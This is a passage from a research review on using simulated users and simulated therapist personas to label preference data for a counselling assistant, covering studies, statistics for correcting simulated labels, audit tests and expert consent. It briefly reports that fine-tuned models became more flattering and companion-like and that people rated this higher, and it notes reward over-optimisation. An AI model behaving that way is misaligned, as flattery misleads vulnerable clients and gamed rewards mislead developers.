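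Persona descriptions helped a little, but fine-tuning the simulated user on real users' messages helped more. On WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests scored by language models, the assistant trained with a basic role-played user beat the untrained assistant 55.4% of the time. Starting training conversations with a real user's message raised this win rate to 59.9%, and a version with persona descriptions, such as an instruction to be impatient, reached 61.3%. Using a stronger model to role-play the user brought no significant gain. Training with the fine-tuned user gave a win rate of 68.4%, and fine-tuning a larger model to play the user raised it to 75.0%.

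WildBench may favour the fine-tuned user, because its requests come from the same collection of conversations as the training messages. The study with 283 people doesn't have that problem, although it covered only writing tasks and a small assistant. It suggests that the company would gain more from data on how its clients write than from a more capable model playing an imaginary client. It doesn't settle whether the same is true of simulated raters.

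In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) generated 1,500 personas that differed in age, gender and location, and had a language model choose between answers as each persona would. They then trained a small Llama model to adapt its answers to a user after seeing a few of that user's choices. When a language model judged on the personas' behalf, the trained model beat the original 81% to 90% of the time, depending on the version.

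In the human test, 50 people first compared pairs of answers to give the model examples of their preferences, then judged its answers to 11 new questions. They preferred the trained model to the original 68.2% of the time, and to a model that had only learned to imitate varied answers 72.3% of the time. The advantage was smaller than in the simulated test but still substantial. This is direct evidence that labels from personas can train a model that real people like better.

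Whether people liked the personalisation itself is less clear. In the simulated test, ordinary preference training, apparently without examples from each user, beat the original model 72.4% of the time. The human test didn't include that comparison, so some of the 68.2% may reflect answers that almost everyone would prefer. Singh and colleagues also kept to everyday questions, such as travel preferences, and avoided disputes about values.

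The method used to make the personas consistent wouldn't work for a persona based on a real expert. When a description didn't settle which answer a persona would prefer, a language model chose one at random and added a detail to the description to justify the choice. Giving an invented user a taste for vegan food misrepresents no one, but inventing a detail about the company's therapist would make her persona more consistent and less like her.

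### Where simulated users and real users part

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu et al., 2026) compared simulated and human verdicts on the same systems. The researchers invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had contributed to the PRISM collection of chatbot conversations two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model, another had information about the person in its prompt, a third had been fine-tuned on everyone's past preferences, and a fourth had been fine-tuned with an additional set of weights for each individual. All the training preferences came from real people, so the experiment tests simulated evaluation but provides no direct evidence about simulated training labels.

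The participants preferred both fine-tuned models to the ordinary one and liked the prompted one least. They rated the individually fine-tuned model 5.8 points above the ordinary one on a scale from 0 to 100, and the model fine-tuned on pooled preferences 4.3 points above it.

GPT-4o then played each participant, using their demographics and what they had written about their values and their wishes for AI. In one version, it ranked the models after reading the person's four conversations, and in the other, it ranked them after holding its own conversations.

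| | Real participants | GPT-4o reading their conversations | GPT-4o holding its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the participant's favourite model | 68.8% | 40.1% | 32.3% |
| Ranked the model shown first as best | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
| Ranked the model shown last as best | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

Participants' own ratings and rankings from the same session agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. GPT-4o got about a third of the way from 25% to 68.8% when it read the participants' conversations, and about a sixth of the way when it held its own conversations.

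Across all participants, however, the strength of preference for each model in the simulated rankings correlated with that in the human rankings at 0.98 or more. A high correlation is easier to reach with only four models to compare. Randomizing the order of the models probably also helped, because over many rankings it largely cancels out GPT-4o's bias towards whichever model comes first.

The simulation was less reliable when the models were close in quality. When GPT-4o read the real conversations, it reversed the order of the two fine-tuned models, which people had rated only about 1.5 points apart. Even if a simulated panel can tell a good assistant from a bad one, it may not detect the difference between an assistant trained with personas built from the company's therapists' judgements and one trained with an LLM judge that has no persona, because that difference may be too small.

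Simulated users also behaved differently from real users during the conversations. Another language model rated their flattery and eager agreement at 3.4 out of 10, against 1.2 for real users, and the naturalness of their writing at 2.3, against 7.3. Simulated users preferred safe policy topics such as remote work and tended to avoid abortion or immigration. Real users' conversations varied most when they discussed their emotional wellbeing, but simulated conversations on that subject were very similar to one another. Testing a counselling assistant on simulated clients could therefore miss much of the variety among real ones.

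In conversations with real people, when either side became more agreeable and flattering, the other tended to become slightly more so at the next turn. But when a simulated user became more flattering, the model tended to become less so. A simulated test could therefore miss cases where an assistant and a distressed client gradually reinforce each other's view of a situation.

Human approval is also an imperfect measure. Kirk and colleagues found that fine-tuning made the models more flattering and more likely to present themselves as companions, and that people rated replies with these traits more highly, even after adjusting for length. Clients might like a counselling assistant for habits that a therapist would criticise.

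### What experts concluded

The complete case most similar to the company's is PsyCoPref, a dataset of about 36,000 preference pairs for counselling. For *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) collected 26,483 messages from people seeking help. For each message, they randomly chose four language models from a pool of 20 to reply as therapists.

Zhang and colleagues developed seven principles with specialists in social work and psychiatry, and GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 5 on each. The principles were empathy, relevance, clarity, avoiding harm, encouraging self-exploration, supporting the client's autonomy and suiting the client's readiness to change. The researchers averaged each reply's scores and kept pairs of replies whose averages differed by at least one point. The labels therefore came from written principles, as in *Constitutional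 AI*, rather than from simulations of individual therapists.

Two professional therapists then judged 200 of the pairs. They agreed with each other on 174, or 87%. One agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 184 pairs and the other on 170, an average of 88.5%. The highest possible average was 93.5%, because no label could match both therapists on the 26 pairs where they disagreed. The published counts imply that the labels matched both therapists on 164 pairs and contradicted both on 10. If those 200 pairs are typical, both therapists would disagree with the labels on about 5% of the 34,329 training pairs, or roughly 1,700.

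Zhang and colleagues found this high agreement after removing the close cases. The company's assistant will often write two replies of similar quality, and we can't infer from this result how well GPT-4o would choose between them.

Reward models trained on the dataset predicted GPT-4o's preferences on new pairs about 98% of the time. These pairs were especially clear, since each paired the highest-scoring reply with the lowest. The therapists had agreed with GPT-4o less often, so the 98% figure can't be treated as a measure of agreement with therapists.

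Zhang and colleagues next trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in several rounds. In each round, the Llama model wrote eight replies to each message, and the reward model picked the best and worst as a new training pair. GPT-4o then compared the trained model's replies with its own, using the same principles that had been used to produce the labels.

| Comparisons with GPT-4o won, according to GPT-4o | No length limit | Replies of similar length |
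|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| After training on the fixed dataset | 72.9% | 49.3% |
| After training in several rounds | 87.0% | 77.0% |

Reply length accounts for part of the success. The model trained only on the fixed dataset clearly beat GPT-4o when reply length was unrestricted, but the two were level when their replies were of similar length. The version trained in several rounds kept most of its advantage.

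The therapists also judged these results, which makes the study much more informative than a test by GPT-4o alone. They compared 200 pairs of replies, half with the length limit, and agreed with GPT-4o's judgment 82.5% of the time. They preferred the trained model overall both with and without the limit, although without it they found the model's replies less clear than GPT-4o's. A counselling model trained on AI labels can therefore write single replies that some therapists prefer to those of a much larger general model.

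But Zhang and colleagues didn't train a second model on therapists' labels, so nobody knows whether real expert feedback would have worked better. No clients took part, and the therapists who judged the final model had also checked the dataset and used the researchers' principles, so their judgment of good counselling wasn't fully independent.

One published example shows what the principles may leave out. A client describes fearing that relatives will kill them and refusing to eat an ice-cream sandwich because of its packaging. The trained model's reply is warmer and more detailed than GPT-4o's. Both replies ask about other symptoms, but neither suggests a psychiatric assessment. A therapist might suggest one after hearing more, but the dataset covers only single replies, and none of the seven principles is about recognising urgent clinical need. Zhang and colleagues say that a therapist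 should review the model's replies before any client sees them.

*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of simulation more directly, using chess. To train a chess tutor without needing a student to try out every explanation, Yang, Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to imitate real players and to change its move after reading a tutor's advice. Copies specialised to individual players predicted those players' next moves 51.5% of the time, compared with 23.2% for GPT-5.4 given a player's profile in a prompt.

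To train the tutor, Yang and colleagues showed it a position and a real player's mistake. The tutor wrote some advice, the simulated student chose a new move, and a chess engine checked whether the move was better. They trained one tutor with their own simulated student and another with GPT-5.4 as the student. Eight competitive chess players then gave 74 sets of ratings of the tutors' advice, without knowing which tutor had written it.

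| | Free of seriously misleading errors | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Fit to the student (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with the purpose-built student | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The tutor trained with the purpose-built simulation scored best on every measure. But its reward also included two checks that the GPT-5.4 version lacked, a penalty for advice that misdescribed the board and a bonus for the intended teaching style. These checks correspond closely to the two measures with the largest gains. On quality of guidance, which neither check targeted as directly, its advantage over the GPT-5.4 version was only 0.23 points.

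Yang and colleagues argue that the checks are a benefit of having their own simulator, because the checks use its internal representations, which GPT-5.4 doesn't expose. That is a practical advantage, but a separate model could have checked the advice for factual errors in both conditions. Without the same check in both, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from a more realistic student.

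The tutor also trained with a simulation of players in general, not with the individual copies. The simulated student reacted to the advice but never judged it, and the chess engine supplied the standard of success. Counselling has no equivalent of the engine, so a simulated client who appeared to feel better after a reply wouldn't show that the reply was good.

None of these experiments trained a system on labels from simulations of named experts and then asked experts to judge the result. The company could run this test by training one assistant on labels from its therapists' personas and another on labels from an LLM judge with no persona, using the same pairs of replies. Therapists who had supplied no examples could then compare the two assistants' replies without knowing which was which. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. At five minutes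 each, the comparisons would take about 33 hours and cost $2,700 to $5,000 at Mercor's advertised rates.

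## How should limited expert time be combined with simulated labels?

Suppose the company's two therapists, who can't judge all 30,000 pairs, can spare another 40 hours between them. That is enough for 480 judgements at five minutes each. The company could use these to improve the personas, relabel pairs that the personas probably got wrong, correct statistics based on simulated labels, or check the assistant while it trains. One judgement can't always serve two of these purposes. For example, if the company picks a pair because it is difficult, the therapist's answer reveals little about how often a persona is right on ordinary pairs.

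### Building the persona

Building a persona takes the least expert time. PersonaJudge gained little from more than four examples, and a therapist can explain eight judgements in about 40 minutes.

Choosing between versions of a persona takes far longer. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used a strong language model in place of a human expert and tried to make a weaker model score answers the same way. In one method, they wrote 20 scoring guides, each from 10 answers the expert had graded, and kept the three that best reproduced the expert's scores on 800 other answers.

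With 100 held-back pairs, a persona that matches its therapist 80% of the time has a margin of error of about eight points, so if the company tested 20 versions, the top score would mostly be due to luck. The company would do better to compare two or three versions and spend the therapist's remaining hours elsewhere.

### Labelling cases on which models disagree

The two tutoring researchers whose simulated versions agreed too often also took part in the main experiment by He, Zhou and colleagues. The two had spent six months writing a codebook, a set of definitions and examples for 29 things a tutor might do, and revised it each week as they labelled new sessions. He, Zhou and colleagues took the earliest version to see how much a few hours of well-chosen expert help could improve it.

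Six models from different developers used the early codebook to label 6,595 utterances. The researchers measured disagreement on each utterance with the formula

D = −Σ p_c log₂(p_c) / log₂(n)

where p_c is the share of models that chose label c and n is the number of models. D is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when they all choose different labels. If five of the six agree, D is 0.25, and if they split three against three, it is 0.39.

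The researchers then tried three ways of getting the experts' help with the disputed cases. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the codebook revisions in each. The six models applied every version of the codebook to 4,032 new utterances, and the table shows how often their combined labels matched the experts' consensus.

| Source of the codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | – | 53.4% |
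| Revised by a model alone | none | 53.1% |
| Experts edited a model's revisions | 0.9 hours | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answered a model's questions about unclear rules | 3.0 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts labelled disputed cases and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own revision over six months | about 300 hours, including all labelling | 57.8% |

Each expert labelled 60 disputed cases and gave reasons, without seeing the models' answers. Those 120 labels and their reasons improved the codebook more than anything else the researchers tried, and helped most with the labels that had caused the most disagreement. This fits the earlier evidence that reasons are useful when an expert records them beside the cases they explain. The experts rated the mental effort of labelling at 3.5 out of 7, compared with 7 for answering questions about rules.

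However, the experts labelled these cases after finishing the six-month project, so in those three hours they drew on what they had learned in the previous 300. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a newcomer could skip those months. The experts also did the three tasks in the same order, with labelling last. No group explained randomly chosen cases, so some of the gain may come from asking for labels and reasons at all, rather than from choosing disputed cases.

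The counselling company could copy the method by having several models judge its pairs and giving the therapists those on which the models disagree. This would miss pairs on which the models agree but are wrong, as Mikhailov and colleagues' best judges sometimes were, so the therapists also need to judge some randomly chosen pairs.

### Using reward scores to find wrong labels

A reward model can also point to labels that need checking. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, developed a method that works as follows:

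1. A language model labels every pair, and a reward model trains on the labels.
2. For each pair, the developer subtracts the score of the reply labelled worse from the score of the reply labelled better. A large positive difference means that the label fits the pattern in the rest of the data. A negative one means that it conflicts with that pattern.
3. The developer ranks the pairs by this difference, keeps the labels at the top and automatically reverses those at the very bottom. People judge the pairs just above the bottom.
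4. A new reward model trains on the labels that seem reliable and on the human labels, each repeated four times to give it more weight. The process then starts again from step 2.

Suppose the simulated therapist prefers the seven sleep tips to the question about self-harm, but the reward model has learned from other pairs that such questions are usually preferred. If the reward model scores the tips 1 and the question 2, the tips' score minus the question's score is −1, and the pair may go to the real therapist.

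Xu and colleagues tested the method on two public collections of preference pairs, one about helpful and harmless chatbot replies and the other about summaries. On chatbot replies, GPT-4o's labels matched the reference labels 74.7% of the time, and the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy with human labels for 6% of the pairs. On summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%. Each human label raised accuracy 15.9 times as much as a label on a randomly chosen pair for chatbot replies, and 5.3 times as much for summaries.

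A small percentage of a large collection is still a lot of labels, about 9,700 and 6,500 here. For the company's 30,000 pairs, 6 to 7% would be 1,800 to 2,100 judgements, which would take 150 to 175 hours. That is far less than the 2,500 hours needed to judge every pair, but about four times what the therapists have offered.

The reference labels also made the test easier. Xu and colleagues first trained a reward model on the original human labels, then reversed the labels it disagreed with, which were 25% of those for chatbot replies and 20% of those for summaries. They did this because both collections contain many careless labels, and training on the reversed labels did produce models that an LLM judge rated higher. But the step also removes correct human judgements that are hard for a reward model to predict, which may be what the company is paying its therapists for. In the final comparison,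 which was judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and not by people, models trained with this method had win rates against a common baseline two or three points higher than those of models trained on all the human labels.

The method works only if most of the simulated labels are right about the feature in question. The simulated therapist that favours longer replies labels every pair by the same rule, so no pair would stand out. If a few labels correctly favour a shorter reply, the method may even reverse them. The company needs another way to find a consistent bias, such as comparing the simulated and real therapists' labels on pairs that differ greatly in length.

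How the company adds expert labels matters as much as which pairs it chooses. When Xu and colleagues stopped repeating the human labels and filtering out doubtful ones, five rounds of human labelling raised accuracy on chatbot replies only from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method. This may help explain why Banerjee and colleagues saw no benefit from simply mixing human and synthetic pairs.

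### Expert feedback between rounds of training

Another option is to train on simulated preferences first and use the experts' judgements at the end. Liu, Brie and colleagues (2025) did this in *Eeyore*, with a small Llama model that plays clients with depression so that novice counsellors can practise. They first trained the model on 3,042 real conversations. Then, to get pairs in which one reply was clearly worse, they changed 30% of the details in a client's profile, for example making a severe symptom mild, and had the model reply once from each version. They kept 1,933 pairs in which GPT-4o found that the reply from the original profile fitted better and the other was still plausible.

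Ten mental-health professionals then talked to the trained model and chose between two replies at each turn. The researchers kept 250 of their 317 judgements for a second round of preference training. This order makes good use of expert time because simulated pairs can correct obvious mistakes first, so the experts judge replies from a model close to the finished one. At five minutes each, 250 judgements would take the company's therapists about 21 hours.

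Fifteen counsellors and senior psychology students rated Eeyore above two GPT-4o simulations on all five qualities, though not every difference was statistically significant. An automatic interviewer gave all three systems similarly high scores. Liu, Brie and colleagues never tested the model without the 250 expert judgements, so the effect of those judgements is unknown. The company could test the effect of the final stage on its own assistant by keeping a copy from before that stage and having therapists compare it with the finished version.

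Ye and Benton's main experiment used expert feedback throughout training. Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert, and Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan AI safety experiments with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. A judge based on the same small model as the policy assigned the rewards. At intervals, the researchers paused training, collected the expert's written feedback on new answers and updated the judge.

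Training directly on the expert's own scores took around 100,000 graded answers. The table shows how much of the resulting improvement each method achieved with fewer expert-graded answers.

| Judge that supplied the rewards | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Expert feedback in the judge's prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer graded answers | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
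| Judge fine-tuned on expert feedback | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Putting feedback in the prompt helped the weaker model but made little difference to Haiku. Fine-tuning worked much better for both. The expert's written comments were essential, since a judge that had learned only from numerical scores led to over-optimisation within 200 training steps. A judge that learned only from the comments did as well as one that had both. A therapist might therefore contribute more by explaining what is wrong with a reply than by rating it.

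Even the less demanding methods used thousands of graded answers. The lighter version of Haiku's training began with 3,000 and added 1,500 in each round. If a therapist needed ten minutes to comment on each reply, the first 3,000 would take 500 hours. A real therapist would probably also be harder to imitate than Claude Opus, which has the same developer as Haiku and may have similar preferences. Ye and Benton acknowledge that using a model as the expert simplifies the problem, and they ran each method only once or twice.

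Ye and Benton also found no benefit from asking the expert about difficult answers instead of random ones. This seems to contradict Xu and colleagues, but the two experiments used the answers differently. In Xu and colleagues' method, each human judgement replaces a label that is probably wrong. Ye and Benton selected a handful of answers to guide the scoring of all the others, and unusual cases may be poor guides to ordinary ones.

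### Correcting a result with a few expert labels

Suppose the company wants to know how often a therapist would prefer its new assistant's replies to the old one's. The simulated therapist judges 10,000 pairs and prefers the new assistant in 62% of them. The usual margin of error is only one point, but it doesn't account for the simulation's mistakes.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, provide a way to correct such a figure. The real therapist judges another 200 pairs drawn at random from the same pool, and the simulated therapist judges them too. If the simulation prefers the new assistant in 64% of the 200 and she prefers it in 55%, the simulation overstates the rate by nine points. Subtracting nine from 62 gives a corrected estimate of 53%. In symbols, with N pairs that only the simulation judged and n that both judged,

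estimate = (mean of f over the N pairs) − (mean of f − Y over the n pairs)

where f is the simulated label and Y is the therapist's, each 1 for the new assistant and 0 for the old one. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N)

If the therapist and the persona disagree on 40 of the 200 pairs, the margin of error is 6.1 points, compared with 6.9 points from the therapist's 200 labels alone. The corrected result of 53% is therefore compatible with no improvement, although the uncorrected 62% would have looked like a clear success.

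The simulated labels add little precision, however many the company buys. Suppose the therapist prefers each assistant equally often and the simulation errs equally often in both directions. Her labels then have a variance of 0.25. The difference f − Y is 0 when the two agree and 1 or −1 when they don't, so its variance equals the rate of disagreement. At 80% agreement the variance is 0.20, and with unlimited simulated labels her 200 judgements give the same precision as 200 × 0.25/0.20, or 250, judgements without the simulation. At 65% agreement they give the precision of only 143, so the correction is less precise than ignoring the simulation.

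*PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by weighting the simulated labels according to how informative they are. In this example, the best weight is the correlation ρ between the simulated and real labels, which is twice the agreement rate minus 1. This weight reduces the variance to 1 − ρ² times the variance from the therapist's labels alone, so n expert labels combined with simulated ones are worth at most n/(1 − ρ²) expert labels alone. At 80% agreement, ρ is 0.6 and 200 expert labels are worth at most 200/(1 − 0.36), or about 312.

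| Agreement with the therapist | Correlation | Worth of 200 expert labels, plain correction | Worth with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.3 | 143 | 220 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 250 | 312 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 500 | 556 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 1,000 | 1,053 |

These limits apply to estimating a rate, not to training a reward model. Training on 30,000 simulated labels could work much better than training on 312 real ones if the errors in the simulated labels are random, or much worse if those errors share a bias.

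The same arithmetic helps with planning. To estimate an evenly split preference to within five percentage points, the therapist would have to judge 384 pairs on her own, or at least 246 with a simulation that agrees with her 80% of the time. That saves about 11 hours. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who count predicted labels as real ones will plan studies that are too small.

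The correction requires expert labels that are independent of the simulation, so the company can't measure a persona's errors on the judgements it was built from. For cases where labels are scarce, Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a way to use every label for both building and measuring. The company could, for instance, build five versions of a persona, each without a different fifth of the therapist's judgements, and measure each version's errors on the fifth left out. They found that their method gives more precise results than permanently setting some labels aside.

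The expert-labelled pairs must also resemble the pairs that only the simulation judged. If the company used the disputed cases from its search for wrong labels, it would overestimate the simulation's errors. More complex versions of the method can adjust for some known differences between the two sets, but a random sample is simpler.

When the company wants to know how common a problem is, it can instead correct separately for the cases the simulation misses and the ones it flags wrongly. Suppose the simulated therapist flags 12% of replies as dangerous. On the expert-labelled sample, it catches 70% of the replies that the real therapist flags and wrongly flags 8% of those she passes. If p is the true share, then 0.70p + 0.08(1 − p) = 0.12, so p is about 6.5%, roughly half the share the simulated therapist flagged. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses these two error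 rates in its estimates and lets them vary by type of case. That matters if the simulated therapist easily spots replies that encourage self-harm but misses ones that overlook a warning sign.

Correcting a suspected bias without expert labels can backfire. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports an attempt to remove a judge's preference for longer summaries. People had also rated the longer summaries higher, and after the correction the judge found 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%. The correction helped on another test, where people didn't share the judge's preference. The paper therefore uses a small set of trusted labels to decide whether to make the correction. The company could do the same with pairs in which its therapist chose between a long reply and a short one.

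### Auditing the simulated experts

Before training on simulated labels, the company must decide whether they are good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) provide a yes-or-no test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three people to label a set of cases, typically 50 to 100, so the company would have to recruit a third therapist.

Suppose therapists A, B and C judge the same 100 pairs. The company sets C's judgments aside and checks, for each pair, whether the model's judgment or C's matches more of the other two therapists' judgments, counting ties for both. If the model does at least as well as C on 80 pairs and C does at least as well as the model on 88, C leads by eight percentage points. Calderon and colleagues allow experts a lead of up to 20 points because their time costs much more than the model's. If a statistical test shows that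 C's lead is reliably smaller than 20 points, the model wins against C. The company repeats this for A and B, adjusts for having run three tests, and accepts the model if it wins against at least half of the therapists.

A model can therefore pass even if it agrees with the group less than any of the therapists do. The allowance is a judgement about cost, and the company could choose a smaller one for replies about self-harm.

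Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine of them, at least one model passed. The exception, in which experts compared two conversations with chatbots, is the closest to the company's task. In another dataset, four experts assessed the emotional support that chatbots had given to queer teenagers. GPT-4o passed overall, but when the researchers tested ten aspects of support separately, every model passed on sensitivity and none passed on four others. The failures often involved emotional intelligence or understanding context. An overall pass can hide such weaknesses, so the company should report results for each kind of case as well as for each therapist.

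Small changes to a prompt can also reverse the result. On the same emotional-support data, Gemini 1.5 Flash won against an average of 2% of experts with the original prompt and 61% after four examples were added. The same change lowered GPT-4o's average from 55% to 3%. A test result therefore applies only to the prompt and model tested.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed the requirement that the same people judge every case. It repeatedly draws three human labels per case, replaces one with the model's, and compares agreement among the three before and after. The model passes if disagreement reliably stays no more than 10% above its original level. For example, if the human labels have a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50, the mixed labels need an alpha above 0.45. Across 20 datasets and 18 models, 35% of the combinations passed, or 47% when each model used its best prompt.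 The test often needed only about 100 cases.

These tests suit a company that wants to replace one member of a panel, but they don't show that a persona matches a particular person. Calderon and colleagues prove that always predicting the majority vote gives a model the best possible score on their measure of agreement. Omar and colleagues warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of raters, and suggest testing each group separately. The company still needs held-back judgements from each therapist to test that therapist's persona.

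Those judgements form an expert reference set. Its size depends on how many separate results the company wants. If a persona matches its therapist about 80% of the time, estimating that rate to within ten percentage points takes about 62 pairs. Separate estimates for six kinds of case, such as grief or self-harm, would take 372 pairs from one therapist, or 31 of the therapist's 40 hours. The company would probably have to limit testing to the kinds of case where a mistake could do the most harm.

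The company also has to avoid using the reference set to improve the system. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *Skywork-Reward-V2* how useful expert labels can be when they guide training. In each of eight rounds, they tested a reward model on labels that people had verified. For each pair the model got wrong, they found up to eight similar unlabelled pairs, which language models then labelled using verified examples in the prompt. After a further automatic stage, this produced 26 million preference pairs, and the best resulting reward model beat earlier open ones on seven benchmarks. But the verified labels had influenced the choice of training data, the new labels and the choice of reward model, so they could no longer provide an independent check. If the company works this way, it needs a second set of expert labels that plays no part in training.

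The assistant needs its own checks, even if the persona has been checked. In the experiments that put feedback in the prompt, Ye and Benton collected 100 fresh expert scores after every 50 training steps and stopped if the average had fallen. They found over-optimisation hard to reverse. The expert's scores sometimes fell while the judge's scores still correlated positively with them, so testing the judge alone would have missed the decline. For the company, each check of 100 replies would take more than eight hours, so the full 40 hours would allow fewer than five checks. It could use smaller samples early on, when improvements are usually large, and save larger ones for deciding when to stop.

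A reference set goes out of date. The company should renew part of it when the assistant starts writing different kinds of reply, when a provider updates the model behind the persona, or when a therapist's judgement shifts. The judgements of Lin and colleagues' experts shifted within three months. The tutoring researchers did not update their agreed labels as their codebook developed, so some of the labels used to test the final version may reflect older rules.

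To find out what has changed, the company could have each therapist judge 50 old pairs again without seeing her earlier answers. If she gives the same answers but the persona no longer matches them, the model has probably changed. If she disagrees with her old answers, the persona needs new examples, and labels made with the old persona may need replacing.

### What the experts agree to

A persona lets a company keep using a therapist's judgement after she stops working for it. At the rates Mercor advertises, she would earn about $670 to $1,250 for judging 100 pairs, and the company could then produce 300 times as many labels without paying her again. A therapist who agrees to compare replies hasn't necessarily agreed to let the company simulate her judgement, so the company should ask her about that separately and account for it in her pay.

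The agreement should cover which products may use the persona, for how long, and whether the expert can test it and refuse its release. Using her name needs particular care, because if the persona matches her 80% of the time, she would not have given one in five of the verdicts attributed to her. Her recorded reasons may also draw on real clients, who have not agreed to this, so the company should ask her to leave out anything that could identify them.

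It is especially important to ask the expert because a company can build a persona without their help. He, Zhou and colleagues made theirs from the PhD theses of two people working on the project, but the same method would work on the published writing of someone who didn't know about the project.

Withdrawing consent is harder than giving it. The company can quickly delete the persona's prompt or the weights added by fine-tuning, but an assistant trained on the persona's labels still reflects them. The surest way to remove their influence is to retrain the assistant without them, which is possible only if the company has recorded which persona produced each label.
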